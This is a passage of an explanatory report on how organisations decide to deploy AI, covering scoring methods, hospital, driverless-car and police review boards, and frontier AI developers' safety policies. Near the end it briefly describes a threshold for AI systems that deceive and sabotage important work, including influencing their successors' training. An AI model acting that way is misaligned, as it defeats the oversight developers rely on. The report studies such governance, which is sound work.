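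Unlike the formulas in the 2024 comparison, the standard adapts a fixed rule to the use. It does this by setting minimums, so nobody has to decide how much privacy is worth a given amount of fairness. The result still depends on an honest account of the protection needed, and organisations may assess themselves without outside validation. A pass also doesn't show how much risk remains.

### Confiance.ai and properties that interact

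The French research programme Confiance.ai, whose members include the defence company Thales, borrowed its approach from multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of methods for choosing between options that are better in some ways and worse in others. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Arrange the relevant properties in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the top and specific qualities at the bottom.
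2. Choose a measure for each specific quality.
3. Convert every measure to a common scale from 0 (the quality is absent) to 1 (fully satisfactory).
4. Combine the converted scores, allowing for trade-offs.

The third step accounts for equal increases in a measurement that differ in value. A rise in detection from 70% to 80% may matter far more to a hospital than a rise from 90% to 100%, so the conversion shouldn't treat them alike. Mattioli and colleagues recommend the MACBETH method, in which people compare the differences between levels using words such as "weak" or "strong", and the analyst builds a numerical scale consistent with their answers.

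For the fourth step they warn against relying on a weighted sum, because it assumes that the properties don't interact. On the ward, good detection may be worth little if it only benefits one group. A Choquet integral can represent this. *BACQ* (2024), which uses the method to compare quantum computers, explains that it adds terms for pairs of scores to the weighted sum. With scores a and b, a simple version is

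F = w₁a + w₂b + u × min(a, b) + v × max(a, b),

where the four weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The minimum matters when both scores have to be high, and the maximum when one high score is enough.

Suppose the software scores 0.9 for detection and 0.3 for fairness. A plain average gives 0.6. If each score has a weight of 0.2 and the lower of the two is counted again with a weight of 0.6, the result is 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.18, or 0.42. A system that scored 0.6 on both properties would get 0.6 by either method, so only the weighted formula ranks it above the first system.

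The drawback is that the number of values people have to supply grows exponentially with the number of criteria, as *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) points out. Five properties require 30 values in the full version, and ten require 1,022. Allowing only pairs to interact reduces these to 14 and 54, which is still a lot for a busy hospital board to supply. Confiance.ai had not finished this step in 2023, when Mattioli and colleagues called it "work in progress". Their paper demonstrates measures for individual qualities, so it doesn't show that the combined score would lead to better decisions.

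### AEGIS: thresholds and four possible decisions

The most detailed recent scheme avoids a single score for the final decision. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, present software that decides whether a retrained version of a medical AI system may go into use. It checks each new version in a fixed order, and the first problem it finds determines the decision:

1. If performance is below a safety floor, it rejects the version.
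2. If performance is only just above the floor, or has fallen too far below a fixed reference, it requires a clinical review.
3. If the incoming data have changed moderately, or a combined score for qualities such as fairness is too low, it gives conditional approval with extra monitoring.
4. If it finds none of these problems, it approves the version.

It separately raises an alarm if the version already in use appears to be at risk.

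The researchers tried this on a sepsis model, using records from 20,336 intensive-care patients at one hospital. They tested every version on the same 4,067 patients, whose records they did not use for training. The safety floor for sensitivity was 65%. A version went to clinical review if its sensitivity was below 66%, or more than 1.5 percentage points below the first version's 72.3%. The drift score is the share of monitored features whose distribution has changed significantly.

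| Version | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 72.3–75.3% | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | 80.9% | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 70.2% | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 69.7% | 1.00 | Approve, with an alarm about the version in use |
| 9 | 82.4% | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 42.8% | 1.00 | Reject, with an alarm about the version in use |

The researchers designed the last five scenarios to trigger particular responses, so the table shows only that the rules work as programmed, not that they protect patients. The thresholds were illustrative, and the model used data from each patient's whole stay, which a hospital wouldn't have when it needed the warning.

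The decision on version 8 casts doubt on the rules. Version 8 caught slightly fewer sepsis cases than version 7 but received a better decision, apparently because AEGIS defers the comparison with the reference when it raises this kind of alarm. Its drift score was also above the moderate range that would have led to conditional approval. Afdideh and colleagues argue that when the old version is in danger, the case for replacing it is stronger. That is reasonable if the new version copes better with the changed data, but version 8 was approved based on test patients from before the change. A hospital using such rules should require a clinical review in this situation.

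In the test, differences in sensitivity of up to 12 percentage points between age groups or sexes breached no fairness threshold, so the ward software's ten-point gap would probably have passed too. AEGIS makes every threshold explicit, which helps people find choices like this, but somebody still has to question them.

Another test used real differences between two hospitals. At the threshold for moderate drift, the drift score raised no false alarms. It detected the change in every batch of 500 patients, but in only 11% of batches of 200. A small hospital might therefore have to wait months for a reliable warning.

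### Whether benefits may offset risks

Under all the rules so far, a system can be rejected without considering what happens to patients if the hospital doesn't use it. EU medical-device law makes this part of the decision by allowing a device onto the market if its benefits to patients outweigh its risks. It also requires the manufacturer to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening that balance. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act put more emphasis on making risks as low as possible, though Parliament's amendments softened this. The ward software would have to satisfy both laws, because the Act adds to device law without replacing it.

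The case for weighing benefits is strong on a hospital ward. Suppose 300 patients in group A and 200 in group B deteriorate each year, and nurses working alone notice 70% of each group in time. With the software, they notice 85% of group A and 75% of group B. This creates a gap of ten percentage points between the groups, but nurses notice 45 more patients in time in group A and 10 more in group B. Rejecting the software would remove the gap, but 55 more patients a year would go without timely help.

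Suppose instead that the share for group B falls to 65%. The hospital still reaches 35 more patients overall, but ten patients in group B lose help they would otherwise have had. Both versions would pass a rule that counts only the total. For a similar medical example, Schmitz and colleagues suggest a better test, which accepts unequal improvements as long as reliability doesn't get worse for any group. Only the first version passes this test.

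Another objection to offsetting is that benefits are easy to exaggerate before release, especially for a supplier. The board can address this by asking for the same quality of evidence for benefits as for risks. A forecast that nurses will notice 15% more patients shouldn't be enough to offset a measured gap between groups, but results from a controlled trial might be.

### Whether harms to rights belong on a common scale

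The legal scholar Margot Kaminski has a deeper objection to risk scores. She argues that regulators mostly treat AI risk as something to quantify and add up, although nobody can properly quantify a violation of fundamental rights. Adding up risks also encourages trade-offs for society as a whole, which can neglect harmed individuals and their claim to compensation. For example, a good security rating does not help a patient whom the software discriminates against.

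Publishing the weights lets others object to them, but it doesn't show that the numbers measure the harm. A common argument for weights is that boards can't avoid comparisons, since a hospital that approves the ward software has accepted its fairness problem in return for other benefits, whether or not it wrote down a number. This is a good argument for being open about the comparison. However, Mattioli and colleagues accept that combining such properties is like combining "oranges and apples", and their common scale represents stakeholders' preferences. For example, a hospital manager may be 80% satisfied with the software's fairness while a patient in group B is not satisfied at all.

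Another response is to count something simpler, such as the number of people whose rights the system affects, as the Alan Turing Institute's framework does. The count is objective and helps distinguish a problem on one hospital ward from a problem across a country. But it makes harm to a small minority look minor, even though rights are supposed to protect small groups too.

Minimum standards address more of the objection than the worst-rating rule, which still treats a 3 for fairness as equal to a 3 for privacy. Setting a separate limit for each property avoids that comparison. The hospital could require that no group does worse than it would without the software and that no patient's records leave the hospital unlawfully, then weigh the advantages and disadvantages of the systems that meet both conditions. People would still have to argue about where to set the limits, and a patient harmed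 by a system that met them all would still need a way to complain and obtain compensation.

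## How review boards decide in hospitals, driverless cars and policing

Organisations differ widely in who applies the limits they set. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, leaves the decision to its own senior staff. At the American hospital systems Duke Health and Stanford Health Care, internal committees review AI tools before they reach patients. West Midlands Police, in England, takes its data projects to a committee of mostly outside members, who can advise the force to drop a project but can't make it do so.

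### Waymo: twelve criteria and a Safety Board

Waymo holds a readiness review before it releases safety-related software, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that the company's reviewers use. They fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Criteria | What reviewers want to know |
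|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and possible attacks, and whether the car meets its written requirements |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users; high-severity situations | How the car is likely to drive, compared with a target or a human driver |
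| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Whether staff have dealt with bugs and serious risks, and are watching the cars already on the road |

Waymo tests collision avoidance in conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver pulling out without warning. It compares the software's performance with that of a simulated human driver who is sober and watching the road, and sets a minimum passing score for each group of scenarios. It predicts collision risk by estimating crashes per million miles at each level of severity, then compares the estimates with a human benchmark. "Impeded progress" covers cars that stop where they shouldn't or that staff have to retrieve.

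Some criteria concern the engineers' work more than the car's driving. A release could perform well in every simulation and still fall short on system safety because the engineers hadn't finished the hazard analysis.

Three tiers of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the decision and also approves the targets. The company sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, so nobody can choose one after seeing whether the cars meet it.

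Waymo doesn't publish those targets. A passenger can find out that the company compares its cars with an attentive human driver, but not how much better the cars have to be. Favarò and colleagues want the industry and its regulators to agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum numbers. That is a good reason not to propose numbers for the whole industry, but a weaker reason for Waymo to keep its own numbers private.

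Missing one target does not automatically block a release. The board weighs all twelve criteria together because they overlap, each has blind spots, and some are more mature than others. New criteria usually start as background information and enter the formal review only after the company has tried them out. Still, single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted others already under way. Favarò and colleagues don't describe those events. Hypothetically, the board might accept a small fleet whose cars stop needlessly a little more often than the target allows, but stop the release if one car drives into a flooded underpass during testing, however good the other results are.

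Without an automatic veto, a board can rationalize approving a release that missed a target, and outsiders cannot check how often Waymo's board has approved such a release.

The board also decides how a release happens. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, limit the total mileage, divide that mileage between cities, and set how quickly cars receive the new software. Suppose Waymo predicts one serious collision per 10 million miles and allows a new release 2 million miles in its first month. The expected number of serious collisions is 0.2. If the true rate is five times higher, the expected number is 1, but it would be 10 if the fleet drove 20 million miles.

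A first month without collisions would not prove the prediction right, though. If collisions happen independently, the chance of seeing none is 82% (e^−0.2) at the predicted rate and 37% (e^−1) at the higher one. The company therefore also has to track more frequent events, such as minor collisions and near misses, before it raises the limit.

A separate team writes Waymo's safety case, the structured argument that its review process works. Certified safety experts lead the team, and they did not develop or run the methods they examine. Another internal reviewer then checks the safety case for bias. The reviewers are therefore somewhat independent of the people whose work they examine, but both groups work for Waymo.

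### Duke Health: a checkpoint before each step

Duke's committee reviews an AI tool several times, asking for different evidence as the tool gets closer to patients. The scheme is called ABCDS Oversight, short for Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support, and the medical school and the hospital system run it together. According to Duke Health's *AI Evaluation & Governance (E&G) Program*, the committee keeps a registry of algorithms and evaluates them from development or purchase through to monitoring. A tool goes through four phases, which Gadhoumi and colleagues describe in their review:

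1. **Model development.** The team shows how well the model performs on past records, including records it did not learn from.
2. **Silent evaluation.** The team checks whether the model performs as well on live data as it did on past records.
3. **Effectiveness evaluation.** Some clinicians use the tool, and the team studies whether it improves care.
4. **General use.** The tool becomes widely available, and the team keeps monitoring it.

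The second phase matters because live data often differ from old records. *DEPLOYR*, a 2023 report from Stanford, describes twelve models that predict laboratory results. Researchers ran them silently in the hospital's record system and found that their live performance differed from the earlier estimates. In the invented hospital, a silent evaluation would reveal the late laboratory results before any nurse relied on the alarms.

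A silent evaluation has to last long enough to be informative. Suppose the ward software detects 80% of deteriorating patients, and the board wants the lower end of the 95% interval to be at least 75%. The margin must be no more than five points, which takes

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2/0.05² ≈ 246

deteriorations. If 5% of patients deteriorate, that means about 4,900 admissions, or half a year at a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year.

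The team should collect these data before release because detection becomes harder to measure afterwards. Once nurses act on the alarms, some patients who would have deteriorated will recover, and the alarms that correctly flagged them will look false. In the third phase, the team has to find out whether patients do better when staff use the tool.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes Duke's checkpoints as regulatory stop points, so a tool that fails one should not move on. Duke was managing 52 models this way when it published the framework in 2022, and its programme page gives no newer total. That figure counts models under oversight at any phase, so it measures the committee's workload but not how often it stopped a model.

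A committee makes the decision at each checkpoint. Afdideh and colleagues contrast this with AEGIS, which uses automatic thresholds. A committee can notice a problem that no rule covers, but it can also treat two similar tools differently.

### Stanford Health Care: usefulness, cost and ethics

Every AI system proposed for use at Stanford Health Care needs a FURM (Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models) assessment. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh et al., 2024) describes three stages. The first covers whether the tool is worth having, the second how to install it, and the third how to measure its effects, first in a silent deployment and then in a "loud" one in which staff act on the output.

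Most of the difficult judgements come in the first stage, when assessors define the problem, simulate how useful the tool would be, project its costs and review its ethics. The simulation includes the staff's capacity to respond, which the model's accuracy does not measure. If a model correctly flags 30 patients a day for a clinic that can see only ten, a better model that flags 35 may not help any more patients until the clinic hires more staff.

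A research group called HEAL-AI carries out the ethics review, which it aims to finish within 30 days. The reviewers interview eight to ten people, including patients, the tool's users and the people who proposed it. A standing panel of patients and a panel of AI ethics experts comment on the draft report.

The finished assessment goes to the Data Science Executive Committee, a group of leaders from the hospital system and the medical school. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes this committee as the body that decides whether a proposed use goes ahead. Callahan and colleagues report its first six cases:

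| Proposed use | Patients a year | Expected to pay for itself | One ethical concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for narrowed arteries in the limbs | About 1,400 | Yes | It was meant to reduce missed cases among women and non-white patients, but most patients screened would be white | Moved to implementation |
| Measuring calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Yes | Nobody had settled who would act on the scores | Had not moved ahead; no reason reported |
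| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | No | It might favour patients who already seek care | Did not move ahead |
| Finding a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | No | Other patients might have less access to heart tracings | Did not move ahead |
| Improving medical records and billing codes | About 35,000 | Yes | Patients' bills might rise | Moved to implementation |
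| Identifying sepsis that begins in hospital | About 2,700 | No | Nobody had tested the model in a clinical setting | Did not move ahead |

Cost and the number of patients reached seem to have mattered most. The committee turned down the heart-attack tool because it would reach few patients for its cost. The cancer tool would have needed full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group. Missed cases made the sepsis tool too expensive to run without outside money. Stanford doesn't require every tool to pay for itself, but none of the three that needed outside money moved ahead.

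The number of patients matters because it determines the cost per patient. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to build one model into a hospital's routine. Spread over a year's patients, that is roughly $1,300 each for the heart-attack tool and $6 each for the billing tool. But cost per patient leaves out how much each patient benefits. A faster diagnosis could save someone's life, while better billing codes may raise a patient's bill and provide little benefit. Stanford's simulations are supposed to account for the size of the benefit, and the committee may have had good evidence that the heart-attack tool would add little to existing care. The only published reasons are the small number of patients and the relative cost.

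Ethical concerns did not decide any of the reported refusals. Callahan and colleagues describe a worthy project as one whose ethical problems the hospital can fix by changing the workflow, or can at least monitor. HEAL-AI's page has since put more emphasis on refusal and includes the line "Sometimes, we also help the organization say no," but it doesn't list how many times this has happened.

The assessments take a lot of staff time. In 2024 the team could complete one stage of one assessment a month, and hoped to see three to five tools a year through to deployment. Callahan and colleagues estimated the workload with Little's law, which states that the average number of jobs in progress equals the rate at which they finish multiplied by the average time each takes. With two assessments in progress and one finished each month, each assessment takes about two months on average.

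A hospital with that capacity will want to shorten some reviews, as Stanford did for a tool that used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies to patients' messages. The team reviewed the tool's ethics but did not estimate its usefulness or cost before a pilot. This was defensible for a small trial, which can measure whether drafting saves time, but it would be a poor basis for releasing the tool to every clinic.

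### West Midlands Police: a committee that only advises

The West Midlands Police ethics committee, set up in 2019, reviews tools that the force's Data Analytics Lab wants to build or use. Its rules, set out in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police’s Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), call for a broad membership. The Commissioner is an elected official who oversees the force. Members, who are unpaid, typically include two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant, four local residents who need no particular qualifications, and people from campaign and crime-prevention groups. The force and the Commissioner each have a representative, but neither representative may chair the committee.

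Members usually receive the lab's proposals a week before a quarterly meeting. The lab's staff present each project, answer questions and leave the room. The committee can then ask for more information or recommend approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection. For a tool already in use, it can also advise the force to continue or change course.

The chief constable must consider the committee's advice but doesn't have to follow it. Some projects also need the Commissioner's consent. If either rejects the advice, they must tell the committee and would ordinarily give reasons. In exceptional cases, such as those involving national security, the chief constable can withhold a project from the committee altogether.

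The committee's best-known challenge concerned a tool called Most Serious Violence. The National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office-funded project involving several police forces, designed it to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. The Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes the team's proposal to give each person a risk score, which officers could use alongside other information to plan help or other interventions.

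By then the team had built a trial version and considered it nearly ready for use. The reviewer who had checked the method worked for the company delivering the project, though not on the project itself. A forensic psychologist had reviewed the warning signs the model used, but the team was still looking for an outside organisation to evaluate the model's predictions. The team nevertheless argued that the police should start using the tool, partly because the data were already in police systems, so the effect on privacy would be minimal. This argument overlooked what a score might lead to, which could include officers coming to someone's door, as one police interviewee later observed.

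The committee kept questioning the tool's accuracy. The team gave a figure of 54% for West Midlands data, which an interviewee described as the chance that a named person would go on to commit such an offence. On that reading, 46 of every 100 people flagged would not have done so. The Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020) records that in March 2020 a committee member also said it was unclear what input the team wanted. The team agreed that it needed a plan for consulting the public, but expected the pandemic to delay it.

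Then a coding error came to light. According to the same interviewee, the true figure was much lower than 54%, and the team shelved the tool. Futurism reported that the police had never used it. In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) conclude from interviews that the committee's concerns about accuracy were part of the reason the project did not proceed.

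This is reasonable evidence that an advisory committee can affect a decision, but weaker evidence that it can find technical mistakes, because the members were arguing about a wrong number that the developers had given them. Marion Oswald, one of the researchers, chairs the committee and another has been a member, so they had unusually good access but were partly assessing their own work. They interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six police or lab staff and ten community representatives.

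Minutes from other meetings show that the committee sometimes questions projects or requires changes to them. In July 2020 it asked for more information about two projects to predict where violence would happen, because members worried about bias and about aggressive policing in the places identified. It supported a study of drug-dealing networks only with major amendments to protect exploited children. The Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2020) also record that the committee praised the lab for dropping a model linking community tensions to violence, which the lab itself had done because the data could not support one.

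More recently, the committee reviewed an AI chatbot for the police's non-emergency phone line. The committee now has a broader remit and is called the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. According to its 2024/25 annual report, members' concerns led to two changes: the chatbot tells callers that they aren't speaking to a person, and callers can bypass it to reach one. The panel also asked developers to do further work on the accuracy of an algorithm for identifying high-risk stalking cases and then return.

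### Independence, expertise, thresholds and openness

| | Waymo | Duke Health | Stanford Health Care | West Midlands Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the board refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence | Company staff, with a separate safety-case team | Staff of the hospital system and medical school | Hospital and medical school leaders, with comments from patients and ethics experts | Mostly outside members, whom the Commissioner appoints with the chief constable's agreement |
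| Expertise | Engineering, safety, operations and law | Clinical and technical evaluation | Medicine, data science, finance and ethics | Data science, human rights, policing and local knowledge |
| Fixed thresholds | Yes, but unpublished | Evidence required at each checkpoint, with human judgement | No general pass mark | No general pass mark |
| Openness | Criteria public; targets and decisions private | Framework public | Method and first six outcomes public | Most papers and minutes public |

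The board with the most outside members has the least power. The law may be part of the reason, since a chief constable has to remain responsible for policing decisions, just as Waymo's managers are responsible for its cars. Even so, an organisation could let an outside board block a release until senior managers overrule it in writing and publish their reasons. Managers would still have the final say, but ignoring the board would take more effort than it does now.

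Expertise is harder to combine with independence. The people who know most about Waymo's software work for Waymo, while several police committee members told Oswald and colleagues that they found some technical papers hard to follow. Recruiting more data specialists to the committee helped, but other members came to rely on them, and one said they no longer needed to understand some of the technical material. This is sensible if the specialists are right, but the local residents can't easily challenge them.

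The lack of a fixed threshold also made the committee's judgements less consistent. It objected to 54% for the violence tool. Another model, which predicted whether offenders would commit high-harm crimes, had a precision of 38% between September 2021 and April 2022, so about 62 of every 100 people it flagged did not commit such crimes. Oswald and colleagues found no recorded comment from the committee on this drop, although members received evaluations of the model in November 2022.

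Some facts may excuse the committee. The minutes aren't a full transcript, offender managers made little use of the prediction, and an early test of a rebuilt version showed much better precision. The committee had also done useful work on the model by persuading the lab to remove records of stop-and-searches in which officers found nothing. Still, a minimum precision agreed at the start would have made the drop hard to overlook. The committee might not know the right minimum for a new kind of tool, but it could at least choose a level that triggers another review.

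The police committee's clearest advantage is its openness. Because it publishes papers and minutes, researchers could notice that it had challenged one figure and apparently passed over a lower one. Outsiders have no minutes to show whether Waymo's Safety Board is any more consistent.

### How boards fail, and what they have tried

A committee can review a project too late or too early. The violence tool reached the committee after its developers had built a trial version and were convinced that the police should use it. At that stage, a fundamental objection means wasted money and disappointed colleagues. If a project comes too early, there may be little to review. In January 2025 the committee gave no formal advice on AI-enabled safety cameras because the police had no funding for them yet, according to the Commissioner's *Interim meeting minutes* (2025). It asked to see the project again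 if the police got the funding.

Duke's approach of reviewing a tool several times is sensible because a board can reject a bad idea at the first meeting, before much work has gone into it, and still refuse the finished tool at the last. This works only if the right people attend. The Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) record that in March 2024 the police committee's chair had to ask whether a senior officer would come to future meetings. The lab's data scientists can explain a model, but they don't decide what officers will do with its predictions.

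Boards also depend on evidence from the people who want approval, and sometimes that evidence is only an assurance. In September 2025 the West Midlands panel asked how the force would control access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether officers would be trained to use it. According to The JC, a newspaper, an assistant chief constable replied that the force already had a policy. A month later the force used AI in a report justifying a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a match against Aston Villa. The report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

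The panel had asked a good question, but answering it required a test, and the panel received only a document. It could have asked the force to take twenty reports written with Copilot and check every factual claim against its source. For a predictive tool, a board can ask someone outside the project to rerun the code on a sample of records. Doing so might have exposed the error in the violence tool much earlier. This costs money, and the West Midlands committee has no budget of its own.

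Some AI tools never reach a review board. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, describe a committee at the University of Wisconsin's hospital system that reviews both purchased models and those built in-house. They acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI inside a larger product if the supplier doesn't advertise the product as an algorithm. A hospital could reduce this risk by writing purchase contracts that require suppliers to declare every AI function, including any they add in later updates.

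Pressure to approve is harder to document, because people rarely write it down. One police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused waiting for the committee's permission, even though the committee had no power to give or refuse it. The interviewee was right about the committee's powers, and delay can do harm if a tool would have prevented crimes. But a board will find it harder to ask for another test when colleagues blame it for delays.

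Stanford's ethics team faces milder pressure because it both coaches proposers to make the strongest possible case for their tools and advises the hospital on whether the risks outweigh the benefits. Coaching probably improves many proposals, but a reviewer who has spent a month helping a team may find it awkward to recommend rejecting its tool. Patients and ethics experts read the draft, which gives the hospital some protection. Waymo's separate safety-case team serves a similar purpose, as does the West Midlands rule that the lab's staff leave before the committee deliberates.

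Lab staff told Oswald and colleagues that they sometimes misunderstood the committee's concerns because that last rule left them with only the minutes to go on. The researchers suggest inviting the staff back at the end of the meeting to hear the advice and the reasons for it. This would avoid some confusion without letting them influence the discussion.

We can't tell whether a board is too lenient by counting its refusals. When Liao and colleagues wrote, the Wisconsin committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one case in which a tool performed too poorly to go into use. The committee may have approved tools too readily, or staff may have filtered out weak ones before proposing them. A better check would be to count how many approved tools delivered the benefits their proposers had promised.

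The West Midlands process was weakest at this follow-up. Projects rarely returned to the committee once officers had started using them, and members considered the system for tracking advice inadequate. One member hoped that nobody was developing a stalled project without telling the committee, but wasn't certain. Police staff also changed jobs often, so the officer who accepted a condition might have left before anyone checked whether it had been met. Oswald and colleagues recommend fixed dates or other triggers for bringing a project back. These reviews are still needed, since West Midlands Police reported in December 2025 that it had four machine-learning models in use.

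Wisconsin gives each tool its own subcommittee, which keeps meeting after release. One tool predicted which days would be busy in an emergency department, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. It worked, but patient numbers rose until the hospital needed the extra doctor every day, so it retired the tool, which a one-off approval would have left running for no purpose.

Small hospitals may struggle to copy any of this. Hussein and colleagues report that most US hospitals use predictive models, but only about two-thirds of these hospitals check the models for accuracy and half check them for bias. They found that published governance schemes tend to be designed for the staff and money of a large teaching hospital. Their alternative has five levels, so a small hospital can start with basic checks and add more as it gains resources. This is practical, but patients in small hospitals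 need accurate alarms as much as patients in large ones. Hospitals with few specialists could share a review board, provided each still tests the tool on its own patients.

Conditions are more likely to last if the board writes them into the approval. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital board approve a specific use and patient group, list prohibited uses, name an accountable clinician and set a review schedule. A new software version, a different data source or a change in how staff work should prompt a new assessment.

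The board considering the ward software could follow this advice and add an expiry date. It might approve one version for six months, on every general ward except the one where nurses record vital signs too rarely. A named doctor would report each month on missed patients and on how often nurses still check vital signs. The software would stop on the expiry date unless somebody renewed the approval, so it could not keep running just because everyone forgot the review. The board should meet at least a month before that date, because switching off a useful alarm through an oversight could also harm patients.

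## Release decisions for general-purpose AI models

The developer of a general-purpose AI model can't list every use in advance, whereas a hospital's board can limit its approval of an AI system to particular wards. The same general-purpose model may summarise a patient's notes and check a bank's code. Reviewers therefore have no intended use on which to base their criteria.

Developers of the most capable models instead start by listing a few catastrophes that a model might help to cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. They work out what the model would have to be able to do, and set that ability in advance as a capability threshold. If a model falls well short of every threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary precautions. If the model reaches one, the developer also needs evidence that its safeguards will keep people from misusing the ability, and that the model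 is unlikely to cause harm on its own initiative. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' published policies of this kind.

A model's failure on such a test can be falsely reassuring, because attackers may get more out of the model than the testers did. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers therefore try to give the model the tools and computing time that real users are likely to give it. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn staff if a model might reach the real threshold before its next full assessment.

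These reviews do not cover most everyday failures. A model that gives confident but wrong advice about a drug dose does not cross any threshold, so a hospital that buys a product built on the model still has to assess that product for its own patients.

### Thresholds and who applies them

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each, High and Critical. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety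 Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. A model reaches the first of the policy's four thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill at deception to sabotage important work, for example by influencing how their successors are trained.

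The fourth threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. Doubling is a stricter test than it sounds because yearly gains multiply. If a normal year of progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed must match two normal years, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

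Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The two bodies must approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway. The reports aren't timed to releases, but Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

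Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its promises. But a company that misses a recommendation can say it never promised to follow it, instead of having to explain a broken promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, welcomes the added openness but notes that Anthropic still largely reports on itself.

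Google's thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Some of these also have lower "tracked" levels, at which the harm would be significant but not severe. A model that reaches one of the main thresholds needs a safety case, and an "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't name, decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the governance section "thin".

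| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at a threshold | Tests showing that safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm | An analysis of the remaining risk, and of whether the benefits justify it | An assessment of residual risk, with a safety case at the main thresholds |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and staff, sometimes outside reviewers | Internal and external experts "as needed" |
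| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board and the Trust, when the case relies on comparison with competitors | Not stated |

At all three companies, employees or other insiders decide whether to release a model, and all three texts allow competitors' behaviour to affect the decision. Google, for example, may treat a release as adding little risk if another company's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, but if five companies each reason that their model adds little to the risk from the other four, all five may release without anyone asking whether the total risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

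### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

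None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so executives chose to restrict the model although the thresholds did not require it. The thresholds would also have allowed them to release it to everyone, which is a weakness in a policy meant to identify dangerous abilities in advance.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had controlled the risk of Mythos Preview by choosing who could use it, but with Fable 5 it relied more on recognising dangerous requests.

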